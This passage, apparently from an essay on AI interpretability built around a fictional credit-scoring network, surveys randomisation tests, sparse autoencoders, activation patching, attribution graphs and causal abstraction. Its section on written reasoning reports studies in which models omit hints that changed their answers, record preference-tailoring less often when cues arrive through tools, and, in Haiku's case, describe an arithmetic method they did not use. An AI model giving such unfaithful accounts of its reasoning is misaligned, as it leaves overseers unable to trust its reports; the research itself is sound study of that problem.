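In Lucie's case, the bank could ask what her score would be if particular entries changed, and its explanations could be weighted sums like those LIME fits. If even the best weighted sum has a large error, the bank has chosen the wrong kind of explanation. If the bank can ask only a limited number of questions, it should repeat the calculation on resampled data and report how much the explanation varies.

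To guard against dead salmon, researchers would compute some measure of fit, T, for the real network and for B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 copies fits as well as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Many of these checks require no retraining, so they are practical even for large models.

For feature attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest that T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the inputs. If a model is a plain weighted sum, its gradients predict these effects perfectly, whether training or chance set the weights. Explanations of the random copies then fit as well as the explanation of the real model, so p = 1 even though the explanation is exactly right. A high p-value therefore shows only that an explanation's good fit is no evidence of anything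 learned in training, not that the explanation is false. The test suits a claim such as "SmartCredit has learned to recognise unreliable payers", but not the plainer claim that late payments lowered this particular score.

Correcting for the number of tests solved the problem in the salmon study, but Méloux and colleagues attribute most of the failures in AI to non-identifiability, a statistical problem that no such correction can fix. Several explanations often fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

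Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off B alone never changes the output, so A seems to be a full explanation. But switching off A alone never changes it either, so B seems to explain it equally well, and a researcher who reports only A has made an arbitrary choice. In this network, a further experiment shows that both nodes belong in the explanation, because forcing either one to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output. When nobody knows which experiment would decide between explanations, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that passes the tests. Similarly, a bank that uses the one-neuron network could tell an applicant with a low income and low savings that either was enough for a refusal.

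The proposal does not stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues concede this and ask researchers to state their choices. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder explains a single output differently, by listing the few dictionary items that are active for one input. Researchers name these items, for example "late payments". The names are informative about the network only if the items reflect something it learned.

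Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 items sampled from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the item, then used the description to judge which examples had the right words marked. The descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control where every word entered the network as fresh random noise, so that no word had a consistent effect, scores fell almost to chance.

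In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people accepted the result but blamed the scoring. Many items from random networks respond to a single word, and an explanation such as "responds to the word 'file'" is easy to write and check. One reply pointed out that Anthropic had trained an autoencoder on a random network in 2023 and had also found many single-word items, along with others that its researchers could not make sense of. Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. Items from later layers responded to a wider spread of words only in trained networks. Training therefore changes the items in a way that the usual score does not detect.

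The results of later tests are harder to attribute to the scoring method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 known features in artificial activations. When some features occurred much more often than others, as happens in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, almost all from among the most frequent, while the fourth found 43%. The first three still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with key parts fixed at or near random values scored almost the same as ordinary ones on how well descriptions fitted (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

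The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. In one large example from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), only 30% of the features were common to runs that differed only in those values. Each run's dictionary of features might still be useful, as Williams and colleagues would say. But SmartCredit may use late payments even if an engineer's dictionary has no feature for them.

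### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text looks like an explanation of that one answer, and it needs no technical training to read. To test it, researchers usually plant a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint made the difference, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The rate they report is

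cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the answer switched to the hinted one.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, before companies trained models specifically to reason at length. Some of their hints were opinions, and others were patterns in where the right answer appeared in earlier examples. The hints often changed the answers, but the reasoning rarely mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two newer reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's own experiment, which used 498 questions and 12 models with downloadable weights, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

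By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the final answers that followed. A customer who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

These figures are not good evidence of steady progress since 2023, because they depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer and applied three automatic procedures to the same texts. The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1, at 39% in Anthropic's test, scored 94.8% by one procedure and 74.8% by another. Much of the disagreement was over whether a passing mention of the hint is enough or the reasoning must treat it as a reason. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one procedure and seventh by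 another.

How a hint reaches the model also affects how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some of the evidence was in the user's message, and some came through a tool that looked up emails or notes. The team counted how often the reasoning behind a matching answer recorded a decision to tailor it to the user. All 15 models did this less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. All of them also did it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. If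 a bank's assistant searched Lucie's social media accounts, the evidence would also be raw and come through a tool.

### Why an omission need not be a falsehood

Written reasoning can fail by stating something untrue about how the model reached its answer or by leaving out something that mattered. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against both in its instructions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an example of the first failure, in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question although a hint had changed their answer. But the hint test counts omissions.

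Suppose a hint leads a model to look harder at answer B, and it finds a good argument for B and follows it. The written argument is then a true account of part of what happened, even if it omits the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that many such omissions occur because any account in words must omit most of the computation. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. They checked whether those texts had still contributed to the answers. In many settings, replacing the whole text with an ellipsis changed the answer in over 20% of cases. When they made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the reasoning one step at a time, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

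Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write their reasoning repeatedly. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They interpret this as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would be enough to produce at least one mention in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, and a user normally sees only one attempt. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

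How much an omission matters also depends on what someone wants explained. The experiment shows that the model chose B rather than its original answer because of the hint. Reasoning that leaves out the hint can't explain that change, even if every sentence in it is true, but it might still correctly explain why the model chose B rather than C.

Other researchers test the steps the model did write down. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts a step as necessary if the answer depends on it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, under 18% of steps were necessary, while in o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. A low figure doesn't prove the steps are false, because a model may reach the same answer another way when a step is missing, as the tiny network does when it loses node A.

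### What failing and passing prove

If an explanation stays the same after someone randomises the weights, it doesn't depend on the weights and can't support any claim about what they do. The bank could not use such a method to look for faults in SmartCredit. If a method misses a planted cause, that is weaker evidence against it, because it may have reported other causes correctly.

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a method explains outputs correctly. A program that turned the weights into meaningless scores would pass the randomisation test, because its scores would change whenever the weights did. Plain gradients pass for a better reason, but they can still give a score of zero to an input that mattered. A method that finds one planted cause may miss subtler ones. Reasoning that mentions a professor's hint could still leave out an influence that no researcher thought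 to plant.

Among the saliency methods, plain gradients and GradCAM have the best record, since both passed the two randomisation tests of 2018. Gradients also found the deciding object in a 2021 test. The signed scores from integrated gradients are more trustworthy than the pictures. Researchers need to compare the names they give to sparse autoencoder items with a random baseline before anyone relies on them. A model's written reasoning is useful as a lead. If it cites a document, an investigator can remove the document and ask again, but a document it doesn't mention may still have affected the output.

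Changing an input and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, doesn't need this kind of test, because it measures an effect directly. The bank could use it to learn how much difference the late payments made to Lucie's score of 550, but not what happened inside the network between her record and the score.

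## Interventions on a network's internal mechanisms

The bank can change Lucie's record and run SmartCredit again to measure how much her late payments lowered her score. To find out how the network turned those payments into a lower score, an engineer has to change something inside it. In this kind of intervention, the engineer overwrites an activation while the network is running, and the later layers then compute with the new value.

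### Activation patching

The bank couldn't tell Lucie what the neuron with the output 13,483 had to do with her creditworthiness. Suppose she would have scored 640 without her late payments. An engineer can then test the neuron with activation patching, which takes four steps:

1. Run SmartCredit on Lucie's real record, the clean input, and save every activation. The score is 550.
2. Run it on an altered copy of the record, which differs only in having no late payments. The score is 640.
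3. Run the altered record again, but overwrite this one neuron's activation with 13,483, the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the new score with the first two.

If the third run gives 600, the patch has brought back part of the effect of the late payments:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (600 − 640) / (550 − 640) ≈ 0.44.

Restoring this activation alone recovers 44% of the effect. If the score had stayed at 640, restoring the activation alone would have recovered none of the effect.

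The choice of altered input determines which contrast the patch can explain. If the engineer had used a neighbour's record, the two runs would have differed in income, savings and much else, and the neuron could have been carrying information about any of these. With language models, researchers often change a single word. For example, "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" should end with "Anna", but if the second "Tom" is changed to "Anna", it should end with "Tom". This task, called indirect object identification, has become a standard test case.

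The result also depends on the direction of copying. In the tiny network with two interchangeable nodes, A and B, copying A's value from a run on input 1 into a run on input 0 changes the output, but copying it the other way does not, because B alone is enough to keep the output the same. A researcher who patched only in the second direction, one node at a time, would conclude that neither node mattered.

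### From patches to circuits

A single patch tests one component, but a capability usually depends on many. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as the minimal part of a network responsible for a given task. If the network is a graph with neurons V and weighted connections E, a circuit consists of some of those neurons, V_C ⊆ V, and connections, E_C ⊆ E.

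To build a circuit, researchers patch each component, and each connection between components, over many pairs of inputs and keep those that change the output when patched. Then they remove everything else and check whether what remains still does the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measure, circuit error, which is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

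A large network has too many possible circuits to test them all. SmartCredit's 1,280 neurons alone have 2^1280 subsets, a number with 386 digits. Testing one component at a time is practical, but it can miss backup components such as B.

A circuit for a task covers every input for that task, so it is a whole-model explanation of a narrow behaviour rather than of a single output. Researchers still have to work out what each part of the circuit does, often from the inputs that activate that part most strongly.

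### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such an account in language models, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic avoided this problem by studying a stand-in for the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

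A language model of this type alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons, process the information at each token. Anthropic trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. For Haiku it had up to 30 million units, which Anthropic calls features. Each unit reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

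Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active units.

Here y_ℓ is the output of MLP layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of it. The penalty keeps almost all units at zero. In the largest version for Haiku, only about 235 are active per token. The researchers label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. It is an imperfect copy. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test texts. (The researchers had left out easy texts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.)

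To explain one output, they make the copy match the original model exactly on one prompt. They reuse the attention patterns from the original's run on that prompt, and wherever the transcoder's imitation is inaccurate, they add the difference as an "error node". Because these corrections guarantee that the outputs match, the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active units, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

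A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

which is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a unit for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a unit that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow has a strength of 3. The arrows into a unit add up to the total it receives.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related units by hand.

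### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas. The graph contained both a direct route and a route through units for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues tested the second route with a form of patching. When they suppressed the Texas units and switched on units for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

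"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also examines how Haiku writes a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, but the graph suggested that it began selecting a rhyme before it wrote the second line. Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the "rabbit" units also fed into the choice of the earlier word "like".

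The team then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" units made it write a line leading up to "habit". Suppressing the units for both words and switching on units for "green" affected the last word only when the team did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted units for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. These results are strong evidence that activations at the line break can determine how the line ends. They don't show that Haiku always plans its rhymes, since the team found units for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku might not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder might lack the right units.

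A third case concerns whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The hint tests mostly detect omissions, but here Haiku described a procedure that did not appear in the graph.

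Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some failures have a known cause. When Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little beyond an active unit for text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model had found the right option through its attention patterns, which the method takes from the original run without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In other cases, such as a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled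 words were error nodes.

### From one graph to the whole model

An attribution graph explains why the model gave one token in response to one prompt. The graph for Dallas doesn't show how Haiku would answer a question about Oakland, and combining many graphs is hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during". They expected to find a unit that promoted the word in all twelve, but no unit was active on all of them. Each unit covered only some of the contexts, and in larger transcoders each covered fewer.

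The weights of the replacement model offer a more direct route, because they are the same for every prompt. The fixed part of the connection between two units depends on how well what the first one writes matches what the second one reads. Unfortunately, with millions of units sharing the same channels, many pairs have a large weight between them although they are never active on the same text. These weights have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight V between a source s and a target t by a measure of how often both are active together:

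V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t].

This makes many more of the strongest connections understandable, but the formula hides an important connection when one unit reliably switches another off, because the two are rarely active together.

The weights were most useful for arithmetic, where the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 as prompts. Most connections among the units active on those prompts made sense. For instance, units for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into units that promote numbers ending in 5. This comes close to a whole-model explanation of addition in the replacement model. For most other behaviour, the researchers found the connections hard to understand.

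Researchers have since tried to make the method easier to use and to replace parts of it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets anyone draw attribution graphs for popular models whose weights can be downloaded. Parameter decomposition splits the original network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, in which only a few terms should matter for any one input. If it worked on SmartCredit, one term might deal with payment history and another with income, and all the terms together would describe the whole model. Weight-sparse training produces a new model with most weights set to zero from the start, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. The new model is easier to explain, but this would help the bank only if it were willing to replace SmartCredit.

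None of this work had produced a complete account of a large language model by late 2026. Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research directions, alongside more modest ones such as finding tools that help with a particular safety problem.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a different sort of whole-model explanation, one that gives mathematical laws for how training proceeds and how well the resulting networks perform on average. They compare this approach to physics, and the study of internal mechanisms to biology. The bank might use such laws to predict how much more accurate SmartCredit would become with twice the data, but the laws wouldn't identify the part of the model that handles late payments.

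### Same outputs, same steps

Everything in an attribution graph is true of the replacement model by construction, but it may not be true of Haiku. That depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which, unlike behavioural faithfulness, requires the intermediate steps to match as well as the outputs. Suppose an explanation E predicts a state sᵢ for each layer i of a model M, and the model's actual activations at that layer are xᵢ. Then E is explanatorily faithful to M, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ.

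The replacement model can produce the right outputs and still misdescribe how the original model produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, one kind of transcoder showed units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single step. Its graph is shorter and easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model works through a chain of steps.

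Interventions can test this, because two mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs may respond differently when altered. Ameisen and colleagues switched off units in a smaller model related to Haiku and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted and actual influences of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes inside the corrected copy and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, but differed more with each further layer. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, and the evidence for the published cases comes mainly from follow-up experiments on the original model.

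Those experiments also have limits. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, the team had to switch on the relevant units at six times their normal strength. A model pushed that far may behave in ways it never would in normal use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation has something definite to match, because a network's internal steps already amount to an explanation of its outputs, and researchers extract that explanation. They add that researchers have to choose how close a match they need. A rough match may be enough for steering a model, while guaranteeing its safety would require a much closer one.

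Applying their definition raises a practical difficulty. An explanation such as "the network first checks for low savings" predicts a state that is either true or false, but the network's states are lists of numbers. Somebody has to specify which numbers count as "savings are low" before anyone can check whether the explanation matches the network.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes that translation explicit. It compares the network with a simpler algorithm that researchers think the network carries out. A map, τ, translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a compact form of the condition,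 which in slightly different symbols is

τ(Solve(L^I)) = Solve(H^ω(I)).

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L^I is the network under an intervention I, and ω(I) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Solve" means running the network or the algorithm and recording all its values. The equation has to hold for every intervention under consideration, including doing nothing.

The lending network g = max(0, a − max(0, 1 − b)) meets this condition for the algorithm "check whether savings are low; approve if income is high and savings are not low". The map translates an inner activation of 1 as "savings are low" and 0 as "savings are not low". Forcing the inner neuron to either value has these effects:

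| Inner neuron forced to | In the algorithm | Output of g, high income | Algorithm's decision | Output of g, low income | Algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Savings are not low | 1 | Approve | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | Savings are low | 0 | Refuse | 0 | Refuse |

The network and the algorithm agree in every case. The condition also distinguishes g from the one-neuron network f, because f has no inner neuron for the map to translate. No test of behaviour can distinguish these two networks.

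For larger networks, researchers estimate how well the condition holds by patching. They run the network on one input but replace an activation with its value from a second input, make the matching replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which they agree. Because a variable such as "savings are low" may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually first convert a layer's activations h into a new list φ(h) of the same length, swap part of that list, and convert the result back. A program finds a suitable φ by adjusting it repeatedly. φ is normally a linear map, such as a rotation, so each entry in the new list is a fixed weighted sum of the activations.

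### One network, thousands of explanations

A perfect score would be stronger evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could achieve it. Méloux and colleagues tested whether more than one could, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

One network was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A bank might use XOR to flag applicants who have either a high income or high savings but not both. One algorithm finds applicants who have at least one of the two, then rules out those who have both. Another checks separately for high income without high savings and for high savings without high income, then flags applicants who meet either condition. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they explain the same flag differently.

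The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The activations in each circuit were consistent with an average of 535.8 combinations of logical steps, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where patching would confirm them. Both algorithms achieved a perfect interchange score, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

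The problem of multiple interpretations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

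Some of these competing explanations differ less than the totals suggest, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. But choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, since several could be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed, and counted two explanations as incompatible only if they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the best explanation depends on the purpose therefore does not solve the problem either.

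One reply is that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets an engineer predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and point to a recent dispute. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misdescribes what the model usually does. Wu and colleagues answered that such an explanation still supports prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it would not satisfy Lucie, who wants to know how SmartCredit reached her score.

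The other objection is that these networks were tiny and did very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained the same small network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as tasks were added, but only up to four tasks. A large language model has to do far more, which might rule out many competing explanations. But it also has far more neurons, and nobody has counted the explanations in one.

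### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with the map φ. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. They prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions a network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, and that each layer's activations can in principle lead to any output.

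An intervention test can succeed even if the network never computes the algorithm's variables, because a complicated enough map between activations and variables can act as a lookup table. Suppose a layer gives every applicant a distinct pattern of activations. The map can then use the pattern to look up the value the algorithm assigns to "savings are low" for that applicant. When a researcher changes that value, the map can look up a pattern that makes the later layers give the required answer.

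In experiments with flexible maps, language models with random weights scored 100% for matching an algorithm for indirect object identification, a task they cannot do. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do it either, also matched the algorithm. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, flexible maps scored over 80% on untrained networks. We therefore can't learn anything about a network from a high score without also knowing how powerful the map was.

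As the Pythia models trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests reporting the simplest map that works and comparing it with the simplest one that works for a random network.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this assumption up to a point. It notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can encode them non-linearly, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is already strong. If they are right, linear maps will miss real mechanisms, and more flexible maps may suggest mechanisms that don't exist.

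Recent work suggests that using only linear maps doesn't reliably prevent misleading results either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated parts of a network so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In a grammar task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, the most restricted maps in the study, avoided much of this problem but failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

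### When two interpretations count as the same

If many descriptions fit a network, some may be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On this definition, two explanations of SmartCredit would be rivals only if some possible network implemented one but not the other.

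Nobody can check all possible networks, so researchers use an approximation that compares two models directly, without first describing what either one does. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. Then they test whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models work in the same way, the second should look like another variant of the first, so each model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 when that happens and 0 when each model is always closer to its own variant.

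To test whether the congruity score reflects real differences, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built each algorithm into a network by hand and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So the score can distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same outputs, and it also reflects how closely related they are.

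They then studied indirect object identification in trained language models. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Within the Pythia family, the result held between a 160-million-parameter model and a 2.8-billion-parameter one. If this result is reliable, researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one, which would help explain whole models.

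This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. The test can show that two networks work alike, but researchers have to find a circuit before they can make the variants, and finding the right circuit was one of the problems. The score also relies on linear similarity between activations, the same kind of assumption that Sutter and colleagues question. The two ways of computing XOR remain different algorithms, so a researcher who redefined sameness would still not know which one a particular network uses.

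### What a cause leaves open

Patching the original network establishes facts about causes. When the engineer writes 13,483 into Lucie's neuron and the score falls from 640 to 600, changing that activation lowered the score by 40 points in that run, whichever interpretation of SmartCredit is right. The non-uniqueness results concern the further inference from a collection of such effects to the claim that the network carries out a certain algorithm, so they don't threaten the findings about causes.

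Calling the activation "late payments" is a further claim, about what the activation represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Interventions can test the second and third conditions. If removing the information makes the network worse at its task, the network was using it. If copying in an activation from another input makes the network treat an applicant who always paid on time as a late payer, the activation can misrepresent.

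But more than one property can pass these tests. The swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" is equally consistent with the units representing Texas or representing the state whose capital is Austin. Further experiments can narrow the choice, for example by checking whether the same units matter when the model names the largest city in the state. For SmartCredit, the engineer could distinguish late card payments from late rent by using altered records that differ in only one of them. Properties that always occur together are harder to tell apart, because no realistic record would have one without the other.

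If the lending network g instead ran a fire alarm, with a standing for heat and b for smoke, its inner neuron would be active when there was no smoke, and every patch would give the same numbers as in the bank. So patching can show that the inner neuron cancels the effect of a, but not whether the neuron is about savings or smoke.

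## Arguments over whether an explanation must say what a network's states mean

An engineer who has patched every neuron in SmartCredit knows a lot about what causes its outputs, but may still be unable to say what any neuron is about. Philosophers disagree over whether this makes the engineer's explanation of Lucie's score incomplete. Cappelen and Dever think it omits exactly what she asked for, and that the engineer is looking for it in the wrong place.

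### The argument that reasons lie outside the computation

Lucie's third question was which meaningful considerations led SmartCredit to 550. Cappelen and Dever argue that studying the network's internal structure will not answer it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reasons have content. "Lucie paid late" can be a reason for a low score, but a neuron's output of 13,483 can't be one unless it means something.
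2. Nobody can ask why a system said something without knowing what it said.
3. Facts outside the computation fix what a system's states and outputs mean.
4. People explain what they do, and understand other people's explanations, without knowing how brains work.

The third premise starts from the problem that SmartCredit's weights, unlike the lines of an ordinary program, come with no record of what they are for. Cappelen and Dever reject both the conclusion that the network's states have no content and the hope that better tools will extract the content from the computation. They point out that people faced the same problem with brains long before neural networks existed. Brains are also too complicated for anyone to read meanings off their workings, yet people know what their neighbours are talking about. On their view, 550 is a credit score because of SmartCredit's history and surroundings,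 such as its training on assessors' scores and the bank's use of the result.

### How well the premises hold up

The word "reason" has several uses. Rust can be the reason a bridge collapsed, even though a bridge has no beliefs. When a loan officer refuses someone for paying late, the reason is something the officer believes and counts against the loan. Only a reason of this second kind has to be a content that the decision-maker grasps, so the first premise assumes that SmartCredit has reasons of this kind. Someone who doubts this can still tell Lucie that her late payments lowered her score by 90 points, which explains the score on Woodward's account.

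The argument covers more than justification. If an assessor marks Lucie down because they believe that fans of French film don't repay their loans, that bad reason explains the mark without justifying it. But the argument doesn't apply to every kind of explanation, including the kind an engineer wants when asking why CLIP classifies a labelled apple as a phone and how to stop it.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, further support the second premise. If a program prints "Lucie is high risk", its output doesn't necessarily mean that Lucie is high risk, because the program might be using English words to express something else. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic records, and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of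 migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. Whatever these have in common may not fit any human category, such as "disease" or "violence". Before asking why the system picked out the birds, we need some idea of what it was classifying them as.

They suggest that in such a case people could either look for a concept of their own that is close enough or adopt the system's category by introducing a new word for whatever it picks out.

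Lucie's case is easier because she can ask why her number was 550 and not 640 without deciding what the number means. The bank can answer by testing how changes to the entries in her record affect the number. She needs to know what 550 means only if she asks why SmartCredit assessed her as a poor risk.

The third premise is controversial, and philosophers have rival theories of what fixes content. But even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A blue line on a map stands for a river because of the people who drew the map and those who use it, but one still has to look at the map to find out whether there is a river near a certain village. Similarly, SmartCredit's history might make a certain pattern of activations represent late payments, but whether that pattern was active for Lucie, and whether it lowered her score, are facts about the inside of the network. An answer to her third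 question that mentions internal states would need both these facts and facts about SmartCredit's history.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that the reasons belong to SmartCredit as a whole, just as a belief belongs to a person and not to a part of the brain. Someone might then find the reasons by studying SmartCredit's outputs for many different applicants, without looking inside it. Looking inside would still be useful if the outputs fitted two different accounts of the reasons.

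### Unnecessary or irrelevant

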